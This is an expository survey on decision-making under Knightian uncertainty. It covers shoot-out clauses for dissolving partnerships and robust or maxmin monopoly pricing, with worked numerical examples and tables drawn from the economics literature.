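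Economists disagree about whether φ measures attitude alone. Epstein (2010), in *Three Paradoxes for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, describes an urn with one red ball and two others that may be blue or green. A second urn holds one ball labelled r and two labelled b or g, in unknown proportion, and a draw from it settles the colours in the first. Epstein thinks someone who avoids bets on blue because she doesn't know the composition should also avoid bets on the label b. But the smooth model requires her to assign probabilities to the labels and treat bets on them as ordinary gambles. A divider would likewise have to doubt the odds on the chooser's valuation but not the odds on which prior is correct, although the second seem at least as hard to judge.

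Epstein concludes that it is not justified to estimate φ from a person's bets on urns and apply it to another decision. If so, an experimenter could not use such bets to predict the price that the same person would name in a shoot-out. Klibanoff and colleagues replied in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* that their model handles the thought experiments naturally, and that the experiments do not cast doubt on the separation of ambiguity from attitude or on whether the attitude can be measured.

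## What each price earns, risks and does to the allocation

A risk-neutral divider with a valuation of 0.1 has three candidate prices: the hedging price of 0.05, the band price of 0.10 for a uniform prior that may be off by e = 0.2, and the price of 0.15 that she names if she trusts the uniform prior completely. The table shows what she can expect from each price under three assumptions about how wrong the prior can be.

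| Price | The uniform prior is right | Worst prior in the band | Worst of all priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (hedging) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 (band) | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.15 (single prior) | 0.09 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

The worst prior in the band is L, its low-valuation edge. Under L, the chooser sells with probability 0.4 at a price of 0.10 and 0.5 at a price of 0.15. In the last column the chooser is certain to sell, so the divider pays the price she announced for a company worth 0.1 to her.

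### What caution costs

Lowering the price from 0.15 to 0.10 reduces the divider's expected payoff by 0.01 if the uniform prior F is right and raises it by 0.01 if L is. The amounts are equal because, under either prior, her expected payoff falls by four times the square of the distance from that prior's best price. The two best prices are e/4 apart, so naming the wrong one lowers her expected payoff by e²/4 in both cases. If F and L were the only possibilities, the band price would earn more on average than the single-prior price only if L were more likely than F.

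Her prior may also understate valuations. At the high-valuation edge of the band, a price of 0.15 earns her 0.13 and a price of 0.10 earns 0.10. The cautious price therefore earns her 0.03 less, a difference the maxmin rule doesn't take into account.

Going down to 0.05 is harder to justify. It lowers her expected earnings by another 0.03 if the uniform prior is right, and by another 0.01 even if L is right, so she would need more doubt than the band allows. Both higher prices beat the hedging price as long as the chooser is more likely to buy than to sell. A price of 0.10 does worse than the hedging price only if more than half of the probability lies on valuations of 0.2 or less, and 0.15 does worse only if more than half lies on valuations of 0.3 or less. Under the uniform prior those probabilities are 0.2 and 0.3, so 0.10 leaves more room for error.

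### Who ends up with the company

The outcome is efficient if the partner who values the company more gets it. At the hedging price, the outcome is always efficient, because the chooser sells only if she values the company no more than the divider does.

At any other price, a chooser whose valuation lies between the divider's valuation and 2p makes an inefficient decision. When the divider with a valuation of 0.1 names 0.15, choosers with valuations between 0.1 and 0.3 sell to her although they value the company more. When she names 0.10, only those between 0.1 and 0.2 do.

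Suppose the partners' valuations are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. With single-prior prices, the company goes to the wrong partner one time in eight. These mistakes are usually small, because they happen only when the two valuations are fairly close. Van Essen and Wooders calculate that the mistakes reduce surplus by 1/96, averaged over all break-ups. If the partners stay together and each gets half her valuation, their combined payoff averages 1/2, while the higher of the two valuations averages 2/3. An efficient break-up therefore gains 1/6 on average, and the shoot-out loses 6.25 per cent of that gain.

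The same calculation works for the band. Let t be the distance from the divider's valuation to the nearer end of the range in which she hedges. Twice her price then differs from her valuation by t/2. The choosers who make the wrong decision have valuations that differ from hers by anything from 0 to t/2, so the expected loss is t²/8. For low valuations, t runs from 0 to ½ − e. Integrating t²/8 over that range, and doubling the result to include high valuations, gives an average loss of

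(½ − e)³/12.

At e = 0 the loss is 1/96, as Van Essen and Wooders found. As a share of the gain of 1/6, it is (½ − e)³/2, which is 3.2 per cent at e = 0.1 and 1.35 per cent at e = 0.2. The loss falls with the cube of ½ − e because a more doubtful divider departs from the hedging price at fewer valuations, and when she does, she affects fewer choosers, whose valuations are closer to her own.

These percentages assume that the uniform prior is right, which the divider doubts. The band also contains a prior in which every chooser with a valuation up to 0.4 has a valuation of 0.2 instead. If that prior is right and the divider with a valuation of 0.1 names 0.10, 40 per cent of choosers sell her a company that they value 0.1 more than she does. The expected loss is 0.04, eight times the 0.005 that the uniform prior implies for her. Within the hedging range, the outcome is efficient whatever the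 true distribution is.

Efficiency does not steadily rise or fall as the divider learns more about the chooser's valuation. A divider who knows that valuation also produces an efficient outcome, because she makes sure to buy the company if she values it more than the chooser does and to sell if she values it less. Van Essen and Wooders cite a 2018 result by Khoroshilov that the shoot-out remains inefficient unless the divider is certain to know the chooser's valuation. The losses come from dividers who use partial knowledge to gamble on the chooser's decision.

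### Who gets the gain

Suppose two partners value the company at 8 and 6, and joint ownership gives them 4 and 3. Giving the company to the first partner raises the total from 7 to 8. If she is the divider and names a price of 4, the other sells, and each ends up with 4. If the second partner is the divider and names a price of 3, the first buys, and they end up with 5 and 3. In both cases the chooser gets the whole gain of 1.

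Van Essen and Wooders relate these divisions to the Shapley value, a standard benchmark of fairness that pays each player the average of what she adds when players join a group in random order. The Shapley value would be 4 for each partner if a partner alone could secure nothing, and 5 and 3 if a partner alone could claim the whole company. Either division can therefore be defended as fair, but the partners' division depends on who named the price.

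For uniform and independent valuations, the average gain of 1/6 from an efficient break-up divides as follows.

| Divider's prices | Share to the divider | Share to the chooser | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half her valuation | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Band prices, e = 0.2 | 8.1% | 90.55% | 1.35% |
| Single-prior prices | 12.5% | 81.25% | 6.25% |

A divider who trusts a correct prior gets only an eighth of the gain, and the chooser loses 1.5 times as much as the divider wins. Bauch and Riedel therefore attribute the extra efficiency under uncertainty to the divider's weaker bargaining power, which benefits the chooser.

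### Why a partner would rather choose

Because the chooser takes the better deal, her payoff from a price p, if her valuation is x, is

x/2 + |p − x/2|.

The chooser gains from any price above or below half her valuation, but the divider is not guaranteed to gain by announcing a price that differs from half her own.

McAfee proved that when both partners draw their valuations from a single prior, a partner expects more as chooser than as divider, whatever her valuation. Bauch and Riedel extend the comparison to a risk-neutral partner who has the same band of priors for the other's valuation in either role. As chooser, she knows what price a divider with any given valuation would set, and she evaluates her prospects by the worst prior in the band. The table applies their formulas to the uniform case.

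| Valuation | Divider, e = 0 | Chooser, e = 0 | Divider, e = 0.2 | Chooser, e = 0.2 | Divider, e = 0.6 | Chooser, e = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.250 | 0.060 | 0.185 | 0.050 | 0.073 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.313 | 0.250 | 0.293 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.9 | 0.490 | 0.650 | 0.460 | 0.585 | 0.450 | 0.473 |

If the partners have no doubt about the prior, a partner with a valuation of 0.1 always sells when she is the chooser, because no divider names a price below 0.125. She receives 0.25 on average as chooser, compared with 0.09 when she names the price herself.

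A chooser does worst when the divider names a price of exactly half her valuation. While e is below ½, no prior in the band makes that price certain, so she still expects more than half her valuation and strictly prefers choosing, whatever her valuation. At e = ½, this strict preference disappears for a partner with a valuation of 0.5. For larger e, it disappears for all valuations between 1 − e and e, and at e = 1, which is full ignorance, it disappears for every valuation. In an example in the 2022 version of Bauch and Riedel's paper, the preference begins to disappear at e = ¼, but the paper's own theorem and payoff formulas give ½.

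The advantage of choosing depends on the divider's uncertainty. If the divider with a valuation of 0.1 knew that the chooser's was 0.7, she could name a price just under 0.35 and take almost all the gain from the break-up. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2022), in *Playing Divide-and-Choose Given Uncertain Preferences*, find a similar reversal when two people share several divisible goods without a price. Dividing is much better when each knows the other's preferences. When they don't, choosing is better if there are few goods, but dividing is better if there are many. A shoot-out over one company resembles the case with few goods.

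### Does ambiguity deter break-ups?

Bauch and Riedel use these payoffs to explain why the clause discourages partners from ending a business too early. Uncertainty lowers the divider's worst-case payoff towards half her valuation, so she gains little by triggering the clause. Only partners with very low or very high valuations can expect more than half, and even they would rather the other partner triggered it. A partner in a hopeless deadlock can still use the clause, because she can always secure half her valuation.

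The strength of this effect depends on what she gives up by leaving. Suppose that staying is worth half her valuation x and that starting a break-up costs her 0.01 in fees and disruption. With a single uniform prior, naming the best price earns her (x − ½)²/4 more than staying. That exceeds the cost if x is below 0.3 or above 0.7, so 60 per cent of partners would trigger the clause for profit. With a modest doubt of e = 0.2, her worst-case gain exceeds the cost only if x is below 0.1 or above 0.9, so the share falls by two thirds, to 20 per cent.

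Partners who expect their valuations to be similar have even less to gain. If the band with e = 0.2 surrounds a triangular prior that peaks at the divider's own valuation of 0.1, her worst-case gain drops from 0.01 to about 0.0003.

The other half of the argument, that each partner prefers to choose, holds without ambiguity. In the table, a partner with a valuation of 0.1 expects 0.16 more as a chooser than as a divider when e is 0, but only 0.125 more when e is 0.2 and about 0.02 more when e is 0.6. Knightian uncertainty makes triggering the clause less attractive compared with staying together, but it also makes waiting for the other partner to trigger it less attractive. Bauch and Müller (2026), in *Calling the Price or Making the Call?*, explain the rare use of the clause through the difference between the two roles in a model with independent private valuations, including cases with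 risk aversion and unequal shares. This suggests that ambiguity can deter partners from triggering the clause, but that they can be deterred without it.

### Waiting for the other partner

The preference for choosing may also delay break-ups that both partners want. Whoever triggers the clause usually has to name the price, so each may wait for the other to move first. Van Essen and Wooders describe this as a war of attrition, in which delay hurts both sides until one gives in. They report that Brown and Van Essen found such delay in a laboratory experiment.

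This account fits the rarity of shoot-outs as well as Bauch and Riedel's does, but it is less favourable to the clause, because a war of attrition wastes money in partnerships that are no longer worth having, whereas deterrence preserves those that still are. With deterrence, greater ambiguity should discourage partners in a working business from breaking up. In a war of attrition, it should shorten the wait in a failed business, because it makes being the chooser less valuable.

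### When only one partner knows the value

Landeo and Spier (2013), in *Shotgun Mechanisms for Common-Value Partnerships*, offer an explanation without Knightian uncertainty. The company is worth the same to both partners, but only one of them knows how much. In their numerical example, its value under joint ownership is equally likely to be anywhere between $400 and $1,000, and giving it to a single owner adds $200.

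If the informed partner names the price, he names half the company's true value under sole ownership, and each partner gets $450 on average. If the uninformed partner names it, her best price is $450, half the average value. The informed partner then buys when the company is worth more than $900 to a sole owner and sells when it is worth less. When it is worth only $600, for example, she pays $450 for his half and nets $150. On average she gets $375 and he gets $525.

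Each therefore wants the other to name the price. If neither does, each gets $350, which is less than either would get on average by naming it. In one equilibrium the informed partner makes the offer, and in another the uninformed partner does. In a third, the uninformed partner randomises, and the informed partner makes an offer only if the value is close to the average, where his information is worth least to him as a chooser. In this third equilibrium, neither partner names a price 12 per cent of the time.

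A smaller gain from sole ownership can make the problem easier to solve. If the gain were below $150, the uninformed partner would rather stay in the deadlock than name a price. The informed partner would then have no reason to wait for her and would make the offer himself.

The theories differ on who should trigger the clause. In Bauch and Riedel's, it is a partner with an extreme valuation. In Landeo and Spier's third equilibrium, an informed partner triggers it only when the value is near the average. In Landeo and Spier's experiment, neither partner made an offer in 24 per cent of cases, but informed partners made offers almost as often when the value was outside the predicted range (65 per cent) as when it was inside (70 per cent). This is stronger evidence that partners hold back than it is for the precise account of when they do.

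The survey of real-estate investment trusts cannot distinguish between these explanations, because they all predict that partners will rarely use the clause, as does Brooks and colleagues' argument that partners prefer to make ordinary offers. It would be more useful to know the valuations of partners who triggered the clause, or how long they waited. Ambiguity seems most relevant when the partners have different plans for the company and neither knows how much the other's plans are worth. Landeo and Spier's explanation fits better when the partners disagree mainly because one of them has seen the accounts.

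### Symmetric divide-and-choose

Van Essen and Wooders's symmetric version of the shoot-out removes both the difference between the roles and the loss of efficiency under a single prior. Both partners write down a price before a draw picks the divider, and the divider's price becomes the price of a half share. The chooser must buy if her own price is higher and sell if it is lower.

With uniform valuations and risk-neutral partners, the equilibrium price for a partner with valuation x is x/3 + 1/12. A partner with a valuation of 0.1 writes about 0.117, which is still more than half her valuation but less than the 0.15 she would name in an ordinary shoot-out. Because both partners use the same formula and the price rises with valuation, the partner with the higher valuation always writes the higher price and gets the company. Before learning her valuation, each partner has an expected payoff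 of 1/3. Neither has a reason to wait for the other to trigger the clause, since triggering it no longer determines who names the price.

The draw must come after the partners have written their prices. If it comes first, the divider faces the same problem as in an ordinary shoot-out and names the same inefficient price. De Frutos and Kittsteiner instead choose the divider by an auction in which the payment for taking that role rises until one partner accepts it. The shoot-out follows, and the equilibrium outcome is efficient.

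Symmetric divide-and-choose is somewhat less simple than the original. In a shoot-out, the chooser sees the price and then takes the better deal, but here she must commit before seeing it. If she writes 0.117 and the divider has written 0.11, she must pay 0.11 for a company she values at only 0.1.

The efficient outcome also requires both partners to set their prices in the same way. If both write half their valuations, the higher valuation wins, as it does in equilibrium. But if a cautious partner with a valuation of 0.2 writes 0.10 and a Bayesian with a valuation of 0.1 writes 0.117, the company goes to the Bayesian, who values it half as much. In an ordinary shoot-out, the divider's caution alone is enough for the efficient outcome, because the chooser doesn't need to guess how the divider set the price.

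## An ordinary seller with partial information

Like most people who name a price, a seller who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer runs no risk of having to buy at it. She either gets her price or keeps the item. From here on, p is the price of the whole item, not of a half share, and F is the seller's prior for the buyer's valuation.

If the item is worth nothing to her, she earns p when the buyer's valuation is above p and nothing otherwise. Her expected revenue is

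p(1 − F(p)).

Under a uniform prior between 0 and 1, the seller's expected revenue at price p is p(1 − p). The slope, 1 − 2p, is zero at p = 1/2, so the Bayesian price is 1/2. At that price, she sells half the time and earns 1/4 on average.

If the item is worth c to her, her expected payoff is c + (p − c)(1 − F(p)), and under a uniform prior the best price lies halfway between c and the top of the range. For the owner who valued her house at 8, the asking price of 9 is the Bayesian price if she thinks the buyer's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. She then sells with probability 1/10, which raises her expected payoff from 8 to 8.1.

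The divider's expected gain over the hedging price is (2p − x)(½ − F(2p)), where p is the price of a half share. This is the ordinary seller's formula with 2p as the price of the whole company, x as the seller's valuation, and ½ in place of 1. The ½ appears because each chance of having to buy cancels an equal chance of selling. A risk-neutral divider whose valuation is below the median therefore prices the company as an ordinary seller with the same valuation would if she knew that the buyer's valuation was below the median. Under the uniform prior, a divider with a valuation of 0.1 prices the whole company at 0.3, whereas an ordinary seller with that valuation asks 0.55.

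### Why a seller cannot hedge

A divider can protect herself by naming a price of half her valuation, which makes her two possible payoffs equal. A seller gets p if she sells and c if she doesn't, so she can make her payoffs equal only by asking c, and then she gains nothing by selling.

At any higher price she wants the buyer to accept, so a low valuation is always bad for her. Unlike the divider, she has no price at which she switches between fearing a low valuation and fearing a high one, so no price inside the range is safe for her.

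Suppose the seller knows the buyer's valuation is between a and b, with a above c, but has no idea how likely the values in between are. The maxmin price is then a. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, gives a short proof for valuations between 1 and some higher number h. A price of 1 guarantees her revenue of 1, because every possible buyer accepts it. No price or lottery over prices can guarantee more, because the buyer's valuation may be exactly 1.

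If h is 100, she sets a price of 1 for a buyer who might have paid 100. Hartline observes that the worst case for this criterion occurs where there is little to gain, and that the guarantee shrinks to nothing as the lowest valuation approaches zero. At zero, the criterion no longer distinguishes between prices, because the buyer's valuation may be below any positive price. A price of 50 cents and a price of $5 million both guarantee nothing. Carrasco, Farinha Luz and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Selling Mechanisms*, call the solution under full ignorance trivial and assume that the seller knows something about the distribution.

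Discarding dominated prices barely narrows the seller's choice. Asking c is dominated, because any higher price that some possible buyer would pay does at least as well in every case. But no price between c and the highest possible valuation dominates another in that range, because raising the price earns more from buyers who still accept but loses those who would have paid only the lower price.

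### A hostile buyer

Suppose the item is worth c to the seller. A buyer who wants to hurt her, however much he loses himself, refuses every price above c. She then keeps the item, so all these prices are equally good for her. If she asked less than c, he would accept and leave her worse off.

Suppose the item is worth 4 to her and the buyer's valuation is between 6 and 10. If she trusts him to follow his own interest, she asks 6 and gets 6. She would have to ask slightly less if he refused when indifferent. If she expects hostility, her worst-case payoff is 4 at any price from 4 upwards, so the worst case doesn't determine her price.

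In the shoot-out, the two worst cases led to the same price whenever the chooser might value the company exactly as the divider did. When a buyer might value the item at no more than the seller does, the two worst cases agree again, but only in that all prices from c upwards are equally good under both.

Mild spite does lead to a definite price. Suppose no buyer would give up more than k dollars for each dollar of harm to the seller. The highest price that all of them accept is

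(a + k × c) / (1 + k).

If the buyer will give up at most 25 cents for each dollar of harm to the seller (k = 0.25), the seller in the example should ask 5.6. A buyer with a valuation of 6 would then lose 0.4 by refusing and would cost her 1.6, which is exactly his limit. If he will give up a full dollar for each dollar of harm (k = 1), she should ask 5. As k grows, the price falls towards 4, where a sale no longer benefits her.

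### A prior that may be too high

A seller usually has some idea of what buyers will pay. Suppose her reference prior is uniform between 0 and 1, the item is worth nothing to her, and each valuation may be up to e higher or lower than she thinks. Bauch and Riedel used this distribution band for the divider.

Her revenue at a price p is lowest when the probability of a valuation at or below p is highest. Within the band that probability is at most p + e, on the low-valuation edge L. Unlike the divider, she fears L at every price. She therefore maximises p(1 − p − e), and her price is

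(1 − e)/2.

With e = 0.2, the seller asks 0.40 and can count on an expected revenue of 0.16. At the Bayesian price of 0.50, her expected revenue could be as low as 0.15. If the reference prior is right, her caution costs her 0.01, because her expected revenue is 0.24 instead of 0.25. The gain and the loss are both e²/4, the same as the band price brought the divider with a valuation of 0.1.

Ambiguity can only lower this seller's price, whereas it raised the price of a divider with a high valuation. The lower price makes a sale more likely. Under the reference prior, she sells to 60 per cent of buyers at a price of 0.40, instead of 50 per cent, and each extra sale moves the item to someone who values it more than she does.

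If the item is worth c to her, she asks (1 + c − e)/2, provided that c is below 1 − e. If c = 0.9 and e = 0.2, no price gives her an expected gain in the worst case, because on the edge L no buyer values the item at more than 0.8. She can then do no better than keep it. Valuations of 1 − e or more are her closest counterpart to the divider's hedging range, but they lie at the top of the scale instead of in the middle.

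Because the same belief, L, is the worst at every price, the maxmin seller behaves like a Bayesian whose prior is L. An observer who sees a price of 0.40 cannot tell whether she doubts a favourable prior or firmly holds a less favourable one. He also cannot rule out risk aversion, which can lower the price too. For example, a Bayesian who is sure of the uniform prior and whose utility is the square root of her revenue asks only 1/3.

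In *A Point Decision For Partially Identified Auction Models*, Aryal and Kim (2012) apply the same reasoning to a seller setting an auction's reserve price, the lowest price at which she will sell. She has records of past auctions in which bidders called out rising prices. They understate what the winners would have paid, because a winner stops bidding once the others drop out. She knows only that the final price was no higher than the highest valuation, and many distributions of valuations are consistent with that. The distribution obtained by taking each final price as the highest valuation is stochastically dominated by all the others, so it gives the lowest revenue at every reserve price. A maxmin seller can therefore choose her reserve price as a Bayesian would if she believed that distribution.

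Aryal and Kim tested the maxmin rule on simulated auctions. An earlier method gave the seller an interval of reserve prices that might be best, but between 34 and 52 per cent of that interval earned less than having no reserve price. Revenue rose slowly up to the best reserve price and fell steeply beyond it, so setting the price too high lost more money than setting it too low. In one case with records of 100 auctions, the maxmin rule earned about 20 per cent more than the average over the interval with three bidders, and about 4 per cent more with five. This comparison somewhat overstates the rule's advantage, since nobody had recommended picking a reserve price from the interval at random, and in most cases having no reserve price also beat that average comfortably.

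### Buyers she has overlooked

Like the divider under e-contamination, the seller may instead worry that, with probability e, the buyer is of a kind she has overlooked and could have any valuation.

If valuations can be as low as zero and the item is worth nothing to her, the worst possibility is that the overlooked buyer values it at zero. He then refuses every positive price, and her expected revenue is

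(1 − e) × p(1 − F(p)).

The factor 1 − e lowers the seller's revenue by the same proportion at every price, so it does not affect which price is best. With a uniform reference prior, she still asks 1/2 for any e below 1. With e = 0.2, her guarantee falls from 0.25 to 0.20.

The same doubt did change the divider's price. With a valuation of 0.1 and e = 0.2, she lowered it from 0.15 to about 0.119. This is because an overlooked chooser with a low valuation sells to the divider, who loses more the higher her price is, whereas a seller loses only the sale when an overlooked buyer walks away.

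This result requires the lowest buyer valuation to be at or below the seller's own. Suppose instead that every buyer, overlooked or not, values the item at 1 or more, and that the reference prior is uniform between 1 and 4. The Bayesian price is 2, which earns 4/3 on average, while a price of 1 earns 1 for certain. Contamination reduces the guarantee at a price of 2 to (1 − e) × 4/3 but doesn't change the revenue at a price of 1. The seller therefore keeps asking 2 until e reaches 1/4, then drops straight to 1.

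A small change in what the seller doubts can also change the best price. Suppose Nature may move any tenth of the probability in the uniform prior. The worst case for the seller is that the tenth with the highest valuations moves to zero. The probability of a sale falls from 0.5 to 0.4 at a price of 0.5, and from 0.2 to 0.1 at a price of 0.8. High prices lose a larger share of their sales than low ones, so the best price falls to 0.45. Under contamination with e = 0.1, by contrast, every price loses a tenth of its sales.

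Bergemann and Schlag (2011), in *Robust monopoly pricing*, study a seller who knows only that the true distribution lies in a neighbourhood of a given model distribution. They find that a maxmin seller asks a lower price than she would if she were sure of the model, so buyers whose valuations are just below that higher price will now buy the item. According to Carrasco and colleagues' account of this work, the price falls further as the neighbourhood grows. The contamination example, in which the price stays the same as the seller's uncertainty grows, shows that this result depends on which distributions count as near the model.

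Kos and Messner (2015) argue in *Selling to the Mean* that a single fixed price is best for Bergemann and Schlag's seller because Nature has a dominant strategy, a distribution that is worst for the seller whatever price she names. The same is true of the band and of both examples in which she overlooks a tenth of buyers. In these cases, Nature does equally well picking the prior before or after seeing the price, so the price and the worst-case belief form a saddle point.

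### Knowing only the mean

Nature has no such strategy if the seller knows the average valuation and little else. The seller might have enough sales data to estimate the average but not the whole distribution. Or the buyer may now expect the item to be worth m to him but may learn more before he decides. His later estimate can then have many distributions, all with mean m.

Suppose valuations lie between 0 and 1 and their mean is m. A price of m or more guarantees nothing, because the buyer's valuation may be exactly m, and Kos and Messner assume that an indifferent buyer refuses. At a lower price p, Nature wants as much probability as possible at or below p. Valuations below the mean need others above it to balance them. The cheapest way for Nature to do this is to put the low valuations as high as they can go without a sale, at exactly p, and the others at 1. For the mean to be m, the probability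 of a valuation of 1 must be

(m − p)/(1 − p).

That is also the probability of a sale, so the seller's guarantee is p(m − p)/(1 − p). It is zero at prices of 0 and m and has one peak in between, where (1 − p)² = 1 − m. The best fixed price is therefore

1 − √(1 − m),

and the revenue it guarantees is the square of that price.

A uniform distribution has a mean of 1/2. A seller who knows this mean but not the shape of the distribution asks about 0.29, below the Bayesian price of 0.50 and the band price of 0.40. At this price she is guaranteed to earn at least about 0.09 on average, whatever the shape. If the distribution is uniform, she earns about 0.21 on average, compared with 0.25 at the Bayesian price.

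In Kos and Messner's example, the buyer's mean valuation is 3/4 and the best fixed price is 1/2. In the worst case, his valuation is 1/2 or 1 with equal probability. He buys only if it is 1, so the seller earns 1/4 on average.

A Bayesian who held that belief would not ask 1/2. She could ask one cent less and sell to both kinds of buyer, or ask just under 1 and sell half the time. Either price would earn almost 1/2, nearly twice what the maxmin price earns. The maxmin seller cannot take advantage of this, because her worst-case belief changes with her price. If she asks 0.49, the low valuation in the worst case is 0.49. If she asks 0.99, the worst case is a valuation of exactly 3/4, and she sells nothing.

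The best fixed price and its worst-case belief therefore do not form a saddle point, unlike the divider's hedging price and a prior whose median is her valuation. The seller is worse off because she has to move first.

### Drawing the price at random

She can reduce that disadvantage by committing to a lottery over prices, with Nature choosing the distribution before the draw. For a mean valuation of 3/4, Kos and Messner let her choose between prices of 1/3 and 1/2 by tossing a fair coin. If the buyer's valuation is 1/2 or 1 with equal probability, she earns 7/24 on average, about 0.292. The worst distribution for her against this lottery puts a probability of 3/8 on 1/3 and 5/8 on 1. She then sells with probability 5/8 at an average price of 5/12, for expected revenue of 25/96, about 0.260. That already exceeds the 0.25 that the best fixed price guarantees.

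The best lottery spreads prices over a whole interval, from some lowest price t up to 1. The density at each price p is A/p, where the constant A makes the probabilities add up to one, so low prices are more likely than high ones. A buyer with valuation v pays whenever the price drawn is below v. Since each price is drawn with a density inversely proportional to it, every small step in price adds the same amount to expected revenue, and a buyer with valuation v brings in

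A × (v − t)

on average. This expression is a straight line in v, so its average over all possible buyers depends only on the mean. Nature can rearrange the valuations above t as it likes, and as long as the mean stays at m, the seller's expected revenue does not change. Moving valuations below t does not help Nature either. Such a buyer pays nothing, which is more than the straight line would give, and other buyers must have higher valuations to make up the mean.

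The lowest price t solves t(1 − ln t) = m, and t is also the seller's guaranteed expected revenue. At the saddle point, nature chooses a distribution in which the valuation is at least p with probability t/p for every price p from t to 1. Every such price then earns t on average, so the seller is indifferent among them and willing to choose at random. Carrasco and colleagues reached the same solution independently. The table applies Kos and Messner's formulas to four means.

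| Mean valuation | Best fixed price | Its guarantee | Guarantee with random prices | Share of the guarantee lost by fixing the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.134 | 0.018 | 0.068 | 73% |
| 0.50 | 0.293 | 0.086 | 0.187 | 54% |
| 0.75 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.382 | 35% |
| 0.90 | 0.684 | 0.468 | 0.588 | 20% |

When the mean valuation is 0.75, the random price is above 0.62 half the time, so randomising does not simply mean charging less. The seller can risk high prices because Nature cannot concentrate valuations just below all of them at once.

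The guarantee holds only if she charges whatever price the lottery draws. About 30 per cent of the time, that price is above 0.75 and guarantees nothing, since the buyer's valuation might be exactly 0.75. She would then like to draw again. The person who tossed Raiffa's coin to choose between green and yellow had the same difficulty. Carrasco and colleagues show that if the good is divisible, the seller can avoid a lottery by posting a schedule of charges for different quantities. Buyers with higher valuations then buy more, and the seller earns the same from each buyer as she would on average from the random price.

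### What else she needs to know

Kos and Messner prove that without an upper bound on valuations, a seller who knows only the mean, or an interval that contains it, cannot guarantee herself any positive revenue, even with a lottery. Suppose the mean is $100. The buyer may value the item at $1 million with a probability of one in 10,000 and at nothing otherwise. A price of $50 then earns half a cent on average. Knowing the mean more precisely does not help her, because the high valuation could always be higher and less likely while the mean stays the same.

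A higher maximum valuation therefore hurts a maxmin seller. With a mean of 0.75, raising the maximum from 1 to 2 lowers her best fixed price from 0.50 to about 0.42, and her guarantee from 0.25 to about 0.09. A Bayesian who heard that some buyers might pay twice as much would often raise her price. But the maxmin seller holds the mean fixed, so if some valuations may be higher than she thought, more of the rest could be low.

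Kos and Messner show that a seller who knows no ceiling on valuations can still guarantee herself a positive amount if she knows their mean and an upper limit on their variance (how widely they spread around the mean). The guaranteed amount falls as that limit rises. She again draws her price at random, with a density of the form A/p + B. Her expected revenue then depends only on the mean and the variance, as long as valuations stay within the range of her prices. The published treatment by Carrasco, Farinha Luz and colleagues (2018), *Optimal selling mechanisms under moment conditions*, extends the method to a seller who knows the averages of the first N powers of the valuation. Her earnings from each buyer then follow a polynomial of degree N in his valuation, adjusted so that it is never negative and never falls as his valuation rises. The straight line in the known-mean case is the polynomial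 of degree one.

Many sellers cannot draw prices at random, or would annoy their customers by doing so. In *Distributionally robust monopoly pricing*, van Eck, Kleer and van Leeuwaarden (2024) study the best fixed price for a seller who knows the mean, variance and range of valuations. They derive a rule for when she should switch from a low price aimed at a mass market to a high price aimed at a niche.

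Two extreme cases show why she might switch. Suppose valuations lie between 0 and 1 and have a mean of 1/2. If the variance is zero, every buyer values the item at 1/2, and she should ask just under 1/2. If the variance is 1/4, the largest possible on this range, the valuation must be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and she should ask just under 1. She earns almost 1/2 on average in both cases. A cautious seller may therefore set a high price, because if she is certain that valuations are widely spread, she can also be certain that some buyers will pay a great deal.

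### Sales over several periods

Carrasco and colleagues also consider a seller who sells a new unit to the same buyer in every period, knows only the mean of his valuations, and can commit to a whole plan at the outset. His valuation may change over time, and she could base later prices on his earlier purchases. In the worst case, however, his valuation never changes, and she can do no better than repeat the one-period lottery.

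A maxmin seller who can only choose one price at a time may not want to carry out her own plan. She plans for the belief that is worst for her over the whole sale, but a different belief may be the worst once part of the sale is over. Committing to her prices at the start removes this difficulty.

Suppose the seller has one item and two periods to sell it. She knows that the buyer's valuation is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. The buyer does not yet know his valuation, and she faces complete ambiguity about what he will learn before each decision.

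In a sale with only one period, the worst case for the seller at a price p is that the buyer learns only whether his valuation is above or below 2p. If it is below, he expects it to be p on average, so he is indifferent and does not buy. The seller then earns p(1 − p) on average, as if the buyer knew his valuation and it were uniform between 0 and 1. She asks 1/2 and is guaranteed 1/4 on average. If she were sure that he knew his valuation, she would ask 1 and earn 1/2 on average.

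The same method works for other distributions. Replacing each valuation with the average of all valuations up to it gives what theorists call the pressed distribution. The seller then sets the price that a Bayesian seller would set with the pressed distribution as a prior.

Now suppose there is a second period, and a dollar received then is worth 80 cents today. Suppose also that the seller asks 0.45 in the first period. She might fear a buyer who learns nothing and expects her to ask only 0.25 in the second. He thinks the item is worth 1 to him on average, so he gains 0.55 by buying now and 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 by waiting. He waits, then buys for certain at 0.25, which is worth 0.20 to the seller today.

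But this fear makes no sense to her once the second period begins. A buyer who is sure to accept 0.25 is then better for her than the worst case, in which his information leads him to refuse that price a quarter of the time and leaves her with about 0.19. A price of 0.50 guarantees her 0.25, so a seller who still expects the worst will ask 0.50, and the buyer who waited for a price of 0.25 was mistaken. Nature can ruin her first-period sales only by giving the buyer something good to wait for, but by the second period, providing it is no longer the worst outcome for her.

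Research on informationally robust pricing over time removes the conflict by working backwards. In each period, the buyer's information must be the worst for the seller from then on, given that it will also be the worst in every later period. Nature then resembles a player who, like the seller, cannot commit to a plan. As a result, the seller's belief in the second period is the one she expected to hold.

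This requirement also simplifies the buyer's problem. In the second period, the worst information leaves a buyer who refuses indifferent between buying and refusing, so on average he gains no more than he would by accepting without any information. He can therefore ignore anything he might learn later when he decides in the first period whether to wait. The seller then sets the same prices as a Bayesian seller who has the pressed distribution as her prior and faces a buyer who knows his valuation. In the example, this is the ordinary two-period problem with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. She asks 0.45 and then 0.375, and her discounted expected revenue is 0.225.

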